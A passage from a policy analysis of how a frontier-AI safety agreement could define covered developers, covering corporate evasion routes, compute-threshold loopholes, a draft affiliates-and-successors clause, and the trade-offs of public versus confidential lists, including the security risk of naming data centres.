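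A successor clause would have settled xAI's status only if the company dissolved after 29 September, because such a clause would not have corrected a signature in the name of a company that no longer existed. A registered company name and a list of affiliates would have resolved more of the uncertainty. SpaceX in practice accepted that the Accord applied to it by attending the December meeting, and the White House evidently considers it a signatory.

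SpaceX has a board that could form the independent committee the Accord calls for, but a subsidiary run by a managing member may not have a board. SpaceX is also a compute provider, a role the Accord leaves out. Mint reports that SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus 1 data centre.

None of this suggests that Musk combined the companies to avoid the Accord, which did not exist in February. Mint describes the planned dissolution as restructuring before SpaceX's stock-market listing. An agreement has to deal with ordinary reorganisations as well as evasive ones.

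The merger has a clearer effect under SB 53. BetaNews puts SpaceX's 2025 revenue at $15–16 billion, so any frontier developer that SpaceX controls exceeds the law's $500 million revenue threshold, even if the developer has no revenue of its own.

### Hiring a team and licensing its technology

A company can take over most of a developer's work without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI company Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection continued as a separate company. The UK's competition authority still concluded that it could review the deal as a merger, because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal.

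In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. A few days later another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf. If an agreement had passed Windsurf's duties to "its successor", it would have been unclear whether that meant Google, Cognition or both.

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, in non-voting shares, and hired its chief executive. A 50% ownership rule would not cover Scale, and neither would a test that counted only voting shares.

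Competition law is the usual explanation for these structures, and no AI safety agreement was at stake, but the same method would work for evading one. Suppose a new company hired Firm A's researchers and licensed its model, which was trained with 3×10^26 operations. SB 53's compute test would not cover the new company because it had not trained anything. Firm A would still be covered but might have nobody left who understood the model.

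A successor clause should depend on what one firm acquires from another, such as the model weights or most of the team that built them, whatever the legal form of the deal. It should not restrict ordinary job changes, so Firm B would not take on Firm A's duties just by hiring one of its researchers.

### Moving to a state outside the agreement

A company can move its registered office abroad and leave its staff and chips where they are. The United States still taxes the new foreign parent of an American company as American if, after a merger, the American company's shareholders own at least 80% of the parent and the group does little business in the parent's country. Lighter restrictions start at 60% ownership.

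These thresholds encouraged avoidance too. In 2015 the drug company Pfizer agreed to merge with Allergan, which was based in Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company. In April 2016 the US Treasury issued rules that disregarded part of Allergan's recent growth through American acquisitions, which would have raised that percentage. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days later. Its quick withdrawal suggests that a specific rule, quickly revised, can work well even against a very large company.

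There is less evidence about AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Despite the move, when Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China opened a review of whether the sale complied with its technology export rules.

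An agreement can attach duties to several things besides the registered office:

- the place where the company's managers and researchers work;
- the data centre where it trains a model;
- the market where it sells the model.

If Firm A moved its office abroad but kept selling in a party state, the EU's approach of regulating any firm that enters the market would still cover it. That approach would not cover Firm C, which sells nothing. If Firm C also moved its staff and rented chips in an outside state, the parties could do little except restrict that state's supply of chips. Relocation is therefore a much more effective way to escape an agreement with few parties than one that includes every state with large data centres.

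### Reusing earlier models to stay below a compute threshold

A developer can also avoid a compute test by building on work that the test doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this and proposes a fix for each. The paper predates SB 53 and President Trump's rescission of Executive Order 14110, so its account of American law is out of date, but its technical argument still applies.

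**Extensive fine-tuning.** A developer could train a model below the threshold and then improve it with a large amount of further training. Pistillo and Villalobos want to count this, but not the small adjustments that thousands of people make to published models. They look for the smallest increase in compute that measurably improves a model's general ability. In the data they use, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation is about 1%, so they require an improvement of 2%:

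0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. Fine-tuning above that level, whether in one step or several, would count toward the threshold.

This allowance creates a small gap of its own. A developer could train a model with 9.9×10^25 operations, add 14% in later training, and reach 1.13×10^26 without the model counting as over a 10^26 threshold. The EU and California avoid this gap by counting all of a developer's later training.

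A new model can learn from an existing one, for example by distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. In one set of results they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, so tenfold is closer to an upper limit than a typical figure. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such reductions.

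Under one proposal, if the earlier model was above the threshold, the new model would be covered whatever its size. Otherwise, the new model would face a threshold ten times lower, which means 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, or 10^24 instead of the EU's 10^25.

The first fix deals with what they call an "incognito" model, which a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, but uses to train a smaller model for sale. A new company could use Firm C's unreleased model in this way. The authority would have to know that Firm C's model existed, so it needs reports on unreleased models.

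The lower threshold is harder to justify. It could end up applying to almost everyone, because developers now use other models' output so widely. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP. They thought regulators could manage that many, but the number was bound to grow.

Casper and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would count any earlier model the developer trained or paid for, but not resources that others had published for free. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest counting the developer's own releases from, say, the previous six months. They cite DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of R1, which was used to help train it.

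**Enlarging a smaller model.** A developer can add untrained parts to a finished model and then train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. They suggest a threshold of 5×10^25 FLOP for such models, or 2×10^25 FLOP to allow for the largest savings. Firm B's model, at 6×10^25 FLOP, would be covered if Firm B had made it this way, but not if Firm B had trained it from scratch.

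OpenAI's o1 showed that a model can use more compute while answering to make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total. This seems the least practical of their fixes, because the user of an open-weight model decides how long to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect the method to be discouraged because it makes every answer more expensive.

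A developer can also avoid a threshold set only on cost or only on compute by substituting one for the other. Machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive but takes none. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with a model covered if it crosses either one. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety tests never push a developer over a threshold. They would also require an itemised report that an auditor can check, to stop developers from relabelling ordinary research as safety work.

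### Would evasion by a few companies be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies could not easily hide behind accounting tricks or new subsidiaries, because so few can credibly claim to be at the frontier. They expect bad-faith attempts to be "particularly obvious", but do not test this.

Journalists, investors and rivals would probably notice crude corporate restructuring, such as a firm splitting its laboratory into seven companies at the same address. Public filings recorded SpaceX's merger with xAI, and news outlets reported the Inflection deal within days.

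However, an authority that notices evasion also needs the power to act on it. New York Community Bank stayed below its limit openly and legally, and Nettrix remained off the Entity List for months after a newspaper had described its origins. The affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses are meant to give the authority that power.

Outsiders also cannot see much of what determines whether a company is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan could not tell whether OpenAI's o1 had passed 10^26 operations, although OpenAI was among the most closely watched companies in the world. It would be even harder to see that a small model had been distilled from an unreleased one, or that Firm B had moved $250 million from general AI research to another budget. Companies close to a threshold have the strongest reason to do this, and they may attract less attention than the leaders. New subsidiaries are easy to spot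 because there are few companies, but the authority still needs audits and whistleblower protection to check spending and compute.

### A clause on affiliates and successors

The clause below supplements the criteria for developers. It assumes that party states have written it into their own law.

> The Authority adds together the training compute and AI spending of a Developer and its affiliates. Companies that agree to develop a model together count as one Developer for that model. The Authority presumes that a company controls another if it holds at least 25% of the shares or votes, or can appoint most of the directors, but either company may rebut the presumption. Anyone who acquires a covered Developer's model weights, or who both takes on most of the team that built a covered model and licenses its technology, owes the Developer's duties for that model, whatever form the transaction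 takes. The original Developer keeps its duties for anything it retains. A covered Developer must report within 14 days any merger, dissolution, change of name or move abroad, and it remains covered after a move while it has research staff, data centres or customers in a party state. The Authority may disregard an arrangement that has no real commercial or scientific purpose if a main purpose was to avoid these duties. The Developer may appeal to the tribunal.

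Under paragraph 2, Firm A's 40% stake creates a presumption that it controls Firm C. If the firms fail to rebut it, their spending is counted together, at $6.8 billion, and Firm A can't avoid coverage by moving research into Firm C. If they succeed, Firm C is still covered because of its own training run. The presumption would also apply to Scale AI, because the clause counts non-voting shares.

Paragraph 3 would apply to the new company that hired Firm A's team and licensed its model. The final text should limit "acquires" to a transfer from the developer by agreement, so that the paragraph does not apply to people who only download open weights. Under Paragraph 4, the authority would have known which company was behind the xAI name, but the paragraph has little effect on a developer that moves everything to a state outside the agreement.

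## Choosing a vague description, a public list or a confidential list

Drafters have to decide how precisely to define the companies an agreement binds, and who may see the list of companies that fit the definition. These decisions are separate, because an agreement can set an exact threshold and keep the resulting list secret, or use very loose wording and publish the names of the companies that signed.

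| | Names are public | Names are restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise test | Global systemically important banks; the EU's digital gatekeepers | US high-risk chemical plants, 2007–2023 |
| Loose test | White House Accord | US infrastructure at greatest risk; Australia's systems of national significance |

The chemical-plant rules, which Congress let lapse in 2023, combined public criteria with a confidential list. The US Department of Homeland Security published threshold quantities for about 300 chemicals. Any plant that held more than the threshold had to report to the department, which decided which plants were high-risk and did not publish their names. The White House Accord's signatories are public, but no reported text defines "frontier models".

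### Loose wording and exact wording

Vague wording is easier to agree on because each company can interpret it in its own favour. Suppose four firms sign an agreement that covers "companies developing the most advanced AI". Firm A would find it hard to deny that it was covered, but the other three could later claim that they were not. Firm B could say that its training run used only a fifth as many operations as Firm A's, Firm C could say that it has released nothing, and Firm D could say that it does not develop AI.

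Exact wording makes it harder to deny that a rule applies, but it can miss new products. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a 1992 American law on home copying of music. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the standard, so it defined "digital musical recording" in great detail and excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. Digital tape never caught on. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the law did not apply because the Rio copied its music from a hard drive.

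States have used such gaps too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so it did not break the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979.

Vague wording can also cover too much. The same article discusses the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization". A literal reading would make criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans who share a password or look at social media at work. A federal appeals court warned that crimes so common and so rarely prosecuted "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". An authority with a similarly vague definition of "advanced AI" could pursue a company it disliked and ignore that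 company's competitors.

As *Legal Considerations* describes, Executive Order 14110 combined a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations with a broad definition of models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The threshold settled the clear cases, and the broad definition made the purpose of the Commerce Department's later, more detailed rules clear. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, which would provide much the same guidance in an AI agreement.

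A broad description needs an authority to decide which companies it covers. A company can then deny that it is covered only until the authority decides. Without such an authority, the description covers newcomers in theory, but each newcomer decides for itself whether it is covered.

### What publication gives and costs

A company has to know that the agreement covers it, but a private letter is enough for that. The argument for publishing names therefore depends on how other people could use them.

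A public list lets any journalist see when a covered firm hasn't filed its safety report. If the list is secret, a missing report might just mean that the rule doesn't apply to the firm, as with New York's earlier AI rule. A public list also puts pressure on companies that are absent from it. Because the Accord's signatures were public, reporters noticed that Microsoft and Amazon were missing.

A public list also benefits rival firms. Firm A will accept an expensive limit more readily if it can see that Firm B is bound by the same one. With a confidential list, Firm A has that assurance only if it trusts the authority's word.

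One drawback of a public list is that it can reveal commercial information. The combined clause for developers covers Firm B because of its spending and Firm C because of its training run. A list that gave these reasons would give competitors information about Firm B's budget and reveal the scale of a model that Firm C had kept private. The authority could leave out the reasons, but because there are only two criteria, a well-informed competitor might still guess which one applied.

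A list also goes out of date, and companies that are not on it may assume the agreement doesn't bind them. Whether they are right depends on the list's legal effect. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a platform has a gatekeeper's duties only after the European Commission designates it. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the provider of a model above the Act's compute threshold still has its duties if the list is late.

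An AI agreement should follow the AI Act here and say so explicitly. Otherwise, Firm C could start a large training run in March and have no obligations until the next list came out in November.

### Banks, gatekeepers and cloud companies

The best-established public list covers banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, publishes it every November. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) explains that regulators sort the banks into five groups. Banks in the lowest group must hold extra capital equal to 1% of their risk-weighted assets. The requirement for the highest group is 3.5%, but regulators try to keep that group empty, as a deterrent to further growth.

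The criteria used to compile the list are also public. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes the banks' figures on thirteen indicators, the denominators used to calculate their scores, and the thresholds between buckets. Outsiders can therefore check most of the result, and a bank can see what it would have to change to move to a lower bucket.

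The 2026 list of global systemic banks came out on 25 November with the same 29 banks as the year before. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that the only banks to change bucket were BNP Paribas, which moved up, and Japan's MUFG, which moved down. China also publishes a list of domestically important banks, which had 21 names in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China announces new list of systemically important banks* (2026).

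A list like the FSB's takes effect slowly, which is a weakness for AI. The FSB's 2025 list mostly used data from the end of 2024 and set the capital that banks must hold from January 2027, two years later. Large banks change slowly enough for this to work, but Firm A could train and retire a model in that time.

The EU's list of gatekeepers covers large online platforms. A company normally qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. The Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023 and added Booking in May 2024. Each decision specifies the services it covers, so a gatekeeper's other products are not automatically covered. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether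 to add Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, although those services had not met the usual thresholds.

The closest public list to one of compute providers comes from financial regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets three financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities, name technology suppliers that are critical to banks and insurers. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) describe how they chose the first group:

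1. They collected registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts.
2. With national regulators, they assessed how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how easily customers could replace it.
3. They notified the suppliers they considered critical and let them reply.
4. They made their final decisions and published the names.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and two data-centre landlords, Equinix and InterXion. The list appeared 11 months after DORA took effect, according to The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA*. A year later, Libnanews' *Banks* described the regime without mentioning a newer list.

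Some entries on the DORA third-party list name a parent company, such as Accenture plc, and others name a European subsidiary, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that European regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

Britain made its first designations under a similar law in July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) names four companies, all from groups already on the EU list. Britain and the EU named the same legal entity for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but for Oracle the EU named Oracle Nederland B.V. and Britain named Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Treasury told Parliament that its assessments included identifying the most relevant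 entity in each group, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026). If Firm D had subsidiaries in ten countries and the list named only "Firm D", a court would have to identify the relevant entity.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 19, but the law can still affect unlisted suppliers through their customers. In July 2026 the European regulators set out how banks should manage the risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that this put no new legal duties on AI companies, but that banks must impose contract terms on their technology suppliers, including rights to audit them.

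### What happened to companies that were named

Economists have measured what happens to banks when their names come out. The effect depends on what people take the list to mean.

In September 1984 a US bank regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress that the largest banks were too big for the government to let fail. The Wall Street Journal printed eleven names the next day. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in 1990 that the named banks' shares gained about 1.3% more than expected, while banks left off the list tended to lose value. Investors apparently thought the named banks had a government guarantee.

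The FSB's list brings extra duties as well as recognition. Sebastian Moenninghoff, Steven Ongena and Axel Wieandt reported in 2015 that news of the stricter rules reduced the value of the banks they would cover, and that officially naming those banks partly offset the loss. The American insurer MetLife sued over its own designation, and its shares rose about 5% on the day in March 2016 when a court struck the designation down.

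A public list of companies in trouble, by contrast, can hurt the companies it names. In 1932 newspapers printed partial lists of American banks that had secretly borrowed from a government rescue fund. Sriya Anbil found in 2018 that deposits at the named banks fell by 5–7% compared with deposits at unnamed borrowers.

These studies give only a rough guide to AI. No government has promised to rescue the companies on a list of AI developers, so the gains of 1984 are unlikely to recur. But a list of everyone above a high compute threshold would look like a ranking of the leading laboratories, and Firm C might show it to investors. Google Cloud called its place on the EU list "a significant milestone" (Manfra and Brady, 2025, *A new era*). A company that the authority designated because its small model was unusually good at designing viruses would be less likely to welcome being listed, because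 of the stigma. The authority could reduce that stigma by publishing one list that doesn't say who met a threshold and who was designated, but customers would then not learn which company had the dangerous model.

### The American and Australian restricted lists

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) created a confidential list of American infrastructure where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe. Section 9 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to use "consistent, objective criteria" and to update the list every year. Owners of listed infrastructure receive a confidential notice explaining why it was included and can ask the department to reconsider. These safeguards matter more when a list is secret, because a company listed by mistake can't easily appeal to public opinion.

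The order also excluded commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services, so the department would have had difficulty listing a chatbot, no matter how many people relied on it.

In April 2024 the list had around 500 entries, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). President Biden had just ordered a successor, a list of "systemically important entities", which would also stay secret, according to the law firm Wiley's *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms in *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* that work on the new list has begun. President Trump ordered a review of the underlying policy in March 2025.

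Australia calls its equivalents systems of national significance. The minister declares them privately, and their operators can then be required to run cybersecurity exercises, assess their vulnerabilities and prepare an incident response plan, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure Protection) Bill 2022* (2022). *Brief PDR No. MS24-001415*, a ministerial brief on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know, states that the fact of a declaration is itself protected information.

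The Australian government does publish the number of assets and their sectors. *Safeguarding Australia's most critical infrastructure* (Department of Home Affairs, 2025) puts the total at more than 220, in sectors that include energy, communications and data storage. The department has also been consulting on changes to the underlying act.

Secrecy suits these two lists partly because the duties mostly help a power company or a bank protect itself, so the company has its own reasons to carry them out. Companies on the American list even wanted more from it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018), which drew on meetings with them, recommended better access to classified information and a dedicated government office.

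An AI safety agreement mostly protects other people from what a covered company might do. Firm A gains little from reporting a dangerous result about its own model, so its compliance depends more on outside scrutiny, and a confidential list would remove much of that scrutiny. The comparison with infrastructure better fits Firm D's duty to guard its data centres, or Firm A's duty to stop thieves from copying its weights.

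### Partly public arrangements

An authority can publish some facts and hold back others. The old chemical-plant rules had public thresholds and a confidential list. An authority could also publish the companies' names but restrict details of their sites. The EU's list of technology suppliers is close to this, since it names Equinix but does not show which of its buildings matter most to banks.

A third option is a register that only parties and inspectors can read. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate passes each state's declarations to the other parties under confidentiality rules. A confidential register gives competitors assurance without informing the public, provided that nobody leaks it. Leaks become more likely as the number of parties grows. If the parties are all states, Firm A would still know nothing about Firm B's entry unless its government told it.

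*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a different kind of register, which Hadfield proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government how much compute and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they knew of, and the government would keep this confidential. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties. The government could then stop a model's use quickly by suspending its registration.

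This arrangement relies on customers to enforce the rule, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work. It can't keep the names secret, because any buyer can look up any model. It would also miss Firm C, because that firm doesn't deploy any models.

Finally, an authority can keep its list confidential at first and publish it later. Under a 2010 law, the US Federal Reserve names the banks that borrow from its discount window (its standing short-term lending program) about two years after each loan. An AI authority could name the developers it covers after a similar delay. Researchers could then check whether it had covered the right companies, but they would learn of a missing one long after pointing it out could have helped.

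The table describes a case in which Firms A to D are all covered and are themselves parties to the agreement. Under every arrangement except Hadfield's, the authority knows all four names, why each firm is covered and where Firm D's chips are.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | What Firms A to D learn about one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full public list | All four names, the grounds and Firm D's sites | The same |
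| Public criteria, confidential list | The thresholds only | Nothing official; each knows its own status |
| Public names, restricted site details | Four names and roles, but not where Firm D keeps its chips | The same |
| Register for parties and inspectors | Perhaps that there are four entries | All four names |
| Hadfield's register | Buyers such as Firm E can confirm that Firm A's model is registered; nothing about Firms C and D | The same as any buyer |
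| Publication after two years | Nothing in 2026; in 2028, the four names as they stood in 2026 | Nothing official until 2028 |

### Guessing who is on a short list

The differences in the table matter less if outsiders can work out the names. In 1984 a newspaper printed eleven names within a day. The FSB's list has had the same members since 2023, so anyone could have predicted each of the next three lists by copying the previous year's names. Copying the buckets as well would have been right for 27 of the 29 banks in 2026. When the EU named its 19 technology suppliers, the trade publication A-Team Insight wrote that for capital-markets firms the list "primarily confirms expectations".

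Long lists are much harder to guess. Eight of the FSB's 29 banks are American, and at least one of them is very likely on the US infrastructure list, but even all eight would leave more than 490 entries to guess. When Australia's total rose from 81 to 168, the Canberra news site Region could say only that many of the assets were probably in or near Canberra.

Few companies are at the frontier, and most of them have signed public pledges, so the list for an agreement on frontier AI would be short and people could guess many of the names on it. The duties can also reveal which companies are bound. California doesn't need to publish a list of large frontier developers for people to identify them, because SB 53 requires each one to publish a safety framework.

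For the invented firms, an outsider's chances would vary:

- Firm A sells a well-known model and has $4 billion in revenue, so everyone would guess it.
- Firm B has released a model whose training compute researchers could estimate at below 10^26. They would have to know about its spending to be sure that it was covered.
- Firm C has no product, but Firm A's accounts might mention the 40% stake, and investors tend to talk.
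- Firm D's chips draw about 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide from neighbours, planning officials and the electricity company.

A confidential list would therefore give Firm A almost no protection and Firm D only a little. It would mainly hide Firm C, the firm that the public has the fewest other ways to learn about.

A guess that a company is listed is weaker than an official entry, because the company can deny it and the guess does not reveal which criterion the company met. Fear of being identified can still change behaviour. In 2007 and 2008 the Federal Reserve did not name the banks that borrowed from its discount window, but it published weekly totals for each region, which might have allowed people to identify a large borrower. Olivier Armantier and colleagues estimated in 2015 that banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more interest elsewhere to avoid using the window.

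For a short list, the sensible default is to publish names and roles and restrict details that are both sensitive and hard to guess, such as the layout of Firm D's data centres or the security around Firm A's weights. An authority could let a company stay unnamed for a limited time if the company gave specific reasons, such as evidence that publication would increase the risk of an attack. The authority should think carefully before publishing the total number of entries. Australia publishes its total, which reveals very little because it covers more than 220 assets, but if the authority named Firms A, B and D and announced that the list had four entries, people would soon start asking about Firm C.

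## Judging whether a named party becomes a target for attack

One objection to any list of covered parties is that it doubles as a list of targets. The objection rests on five claims:

1. Attackers do not already know which companies or sites matter.
2. The list would tell them.
3. Some of them would act on what they learned.
4. If the authority kept the list secret, the secret would hold.
5. The added harm would exceed what publication gains.

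The risk that naming a company leads to an attack can vary greatly between companies. Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that a foreign intelligence service doesn't know how large a model Firm C has trained, a 90% chance that a published list would reveal it, a 10% chance that the service would then steal the weights, and a 70% chance that a confidential list would have stayed confidential. The chance that publication leads to a theft that secrecy would have prevented is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 5%. Firm A sells a well-known model, so the chance that the service has overlooked it might be 1%, which lowers the result to about 0.06%. A drafter who wants to keep a name secret should be able to defend estimates like these.

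### Attacks and threats against data centres in 2026

The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran soon attacked or threatened American technology companies in the region:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE); another drone damages a third in Bahrain |
| 11 March | The Iranian news agency Tasnim publishes a list of about 30 sites belonging to seven US technology companies |
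| 31 March | Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, threaten 18 companies by name |
| 12 October | Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatens US technology sites if Iran is attacked again |
| 30 November | News outlets report that Rezaei has repeated the threat in an interview with CNN |

*Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage the day after the strikes. *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Tasnim's list, which included the two data centres in the UAE, came ten days after the strikes. So the list did not lead the attackers to those sites.

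Nothing in these accounts suggests that Iran used a regulator's list either. The EU had publicly named Amazon's cloud business as a critical supplier to banks in 2025, but there is no sign that this influenced the choice of target. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that data centres are hard to hide, although Amazon does not usually disclose how many it has. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that after the November threat, some Americans who dislike data centres joked that Iran should attack the ones near them, and a few posted a map of every US data centre.

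Iran also chose companies for reasons that an AI agreement would not use. The Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Amazon sites to find out the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In March they threatened American technology companies, which they accused of helping to select targets in Iran. The Insider's *С 1 апреля КСИР будет бить по инфраструктуре американских ИИ- и IT-компаний* lists all 18 companies, including Boeing, Tesla and the bank JPMorgan but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon. In November Rezaei spoke mainly of economic damage. He claimed that attacks on data centres under construction would cause a worse crisis than that of 1929, but experts interviewed by CNN doubted this, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026).

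The events of 2026 support the claim that somebody may attack a commercial data centre, at least during a war. They don't show how much an agreement's list would add to that risk, because these attackers made their own target lists. A fair test would compare similar sites on and off an official list that the same attackers could read, and no such comparison exists for AI. The result might differ for a small extremist group, which has no intelligence service and may depend more on published information.

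The damage suggests that an authority should guard most closely any information about which data centres back one another up. Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones", so that if one zone fails, others can take over. In September it said that the attacks had affected several zones and that it could not restore data hosted only in the affected region. Knowing the backup arrangements could therefore help an attacker cause lasting harm. An inspector's file might reveal them, though a register of company names does not.

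### Company names, sites and safeguards

Whether a fact is sensitive depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

| Threat | Company's name | Location of a site | Description of safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical attack | Little use without a location | Useful if the site is small or disguised | Very useful, especially on backup power and backup sites |
| Intrusion and theft of weights | Useful if few people know that the company has a powerful model | Little use to a hacker, more to someone who wants to get inside | Very useful, especially on known weaknesses |
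| Threats to executives | Usually leads to the executives' names, which are often public anyway | Home addresses are more sensitive than offices | Useful if it covers guards or travel |

**Physical attack.** A government with satellites would probably find Firm D's building without help, but an office or a small cluster in a rented building is harder to identify. Offices matter because Tasnim's list included many of them, and the March threat told employees of the named companies to leave their workplaces at once.

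**Intrusion and theft.** Hackers can attack a company from another continent, and they already know the names of the leading developers, except Firm C. Firm C has no product, so a public entry would reveal to hackers that it has a model worth stealing.

Publishing general information about security does less harm than publishing details about a named company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a public report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model and five levels of protection. But if an authority published the level that each company had reached, thieves would know which one to try first. Publishing an audit report that describes a fault before the company has fixed it would create the same risk.

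A list does not help a thief who already works at a listed company, because he knows where to look. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

**Threats to executives.** In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel where its parent company was about to hold an investor meeting. Several American health insurers then removed executives' photographs or biographies from their websites. No AI agreement needs to publish where a person will be and when, which is the sensitive information in such a case.

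An agreement can still avoid adding to the risk if its register lists the company's legal name and the address of a compliance office, so that an angry reader has no particular person to blame. The White House Accord instead attached promises to the individuals who signed it in front of cameras. Listing the company protects a junior compliance officer more than a famous chief executive.

The argument that publication makes a company a target is therefore weak for the names of well-known companies and reasonable, at least for a while, for the name of a company like Firm C. It is strong for descriptions of safeguards, and publishing them would bring little benefit, since the public can judge whether a company has passed an inspection without seeing how its alarms work.

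### Whether a confidential list stays confidential

Keeping the names of the bound parties confidential protects them only until the names leak. The US keeps its list of high-risk chemical plants confidential, yet in January 2024 hackers broke into the online tool where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept the plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it had to warn the companies that they might have.

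The risk grows with the number of people who hold a copy. Suppose 20 governments each receive the full list, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it in any year. The chance of at least one loss in ten years is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With three holders it is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The 1% is a guess, but it would have to be much smaller for a widely shared list to be safe.

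A leak can also do more harm than publication would have done. An authority will leave anything dangerous out of a list it plans to publish, but if it expects the list to stay secret, it may put names, locations and security plans in one file, where a thief could get them all at once.

### The nuclear sites that India and Pakistan declare to each other

A list of sites can also accompany a promise not to attack them. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan began to fear a similar attack by India. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts how Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders promised in 1985 not to attack each other's sites, and their governments signed an agreement on 31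 December 1988.

The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has three short articles:

- Neither country may undertake, encourage or take part in any action, directly or indirectly, aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, fuel plants and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material.
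- Each country must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and whenever there is a change.
- The agreement takes effect once both countries have ratified it.

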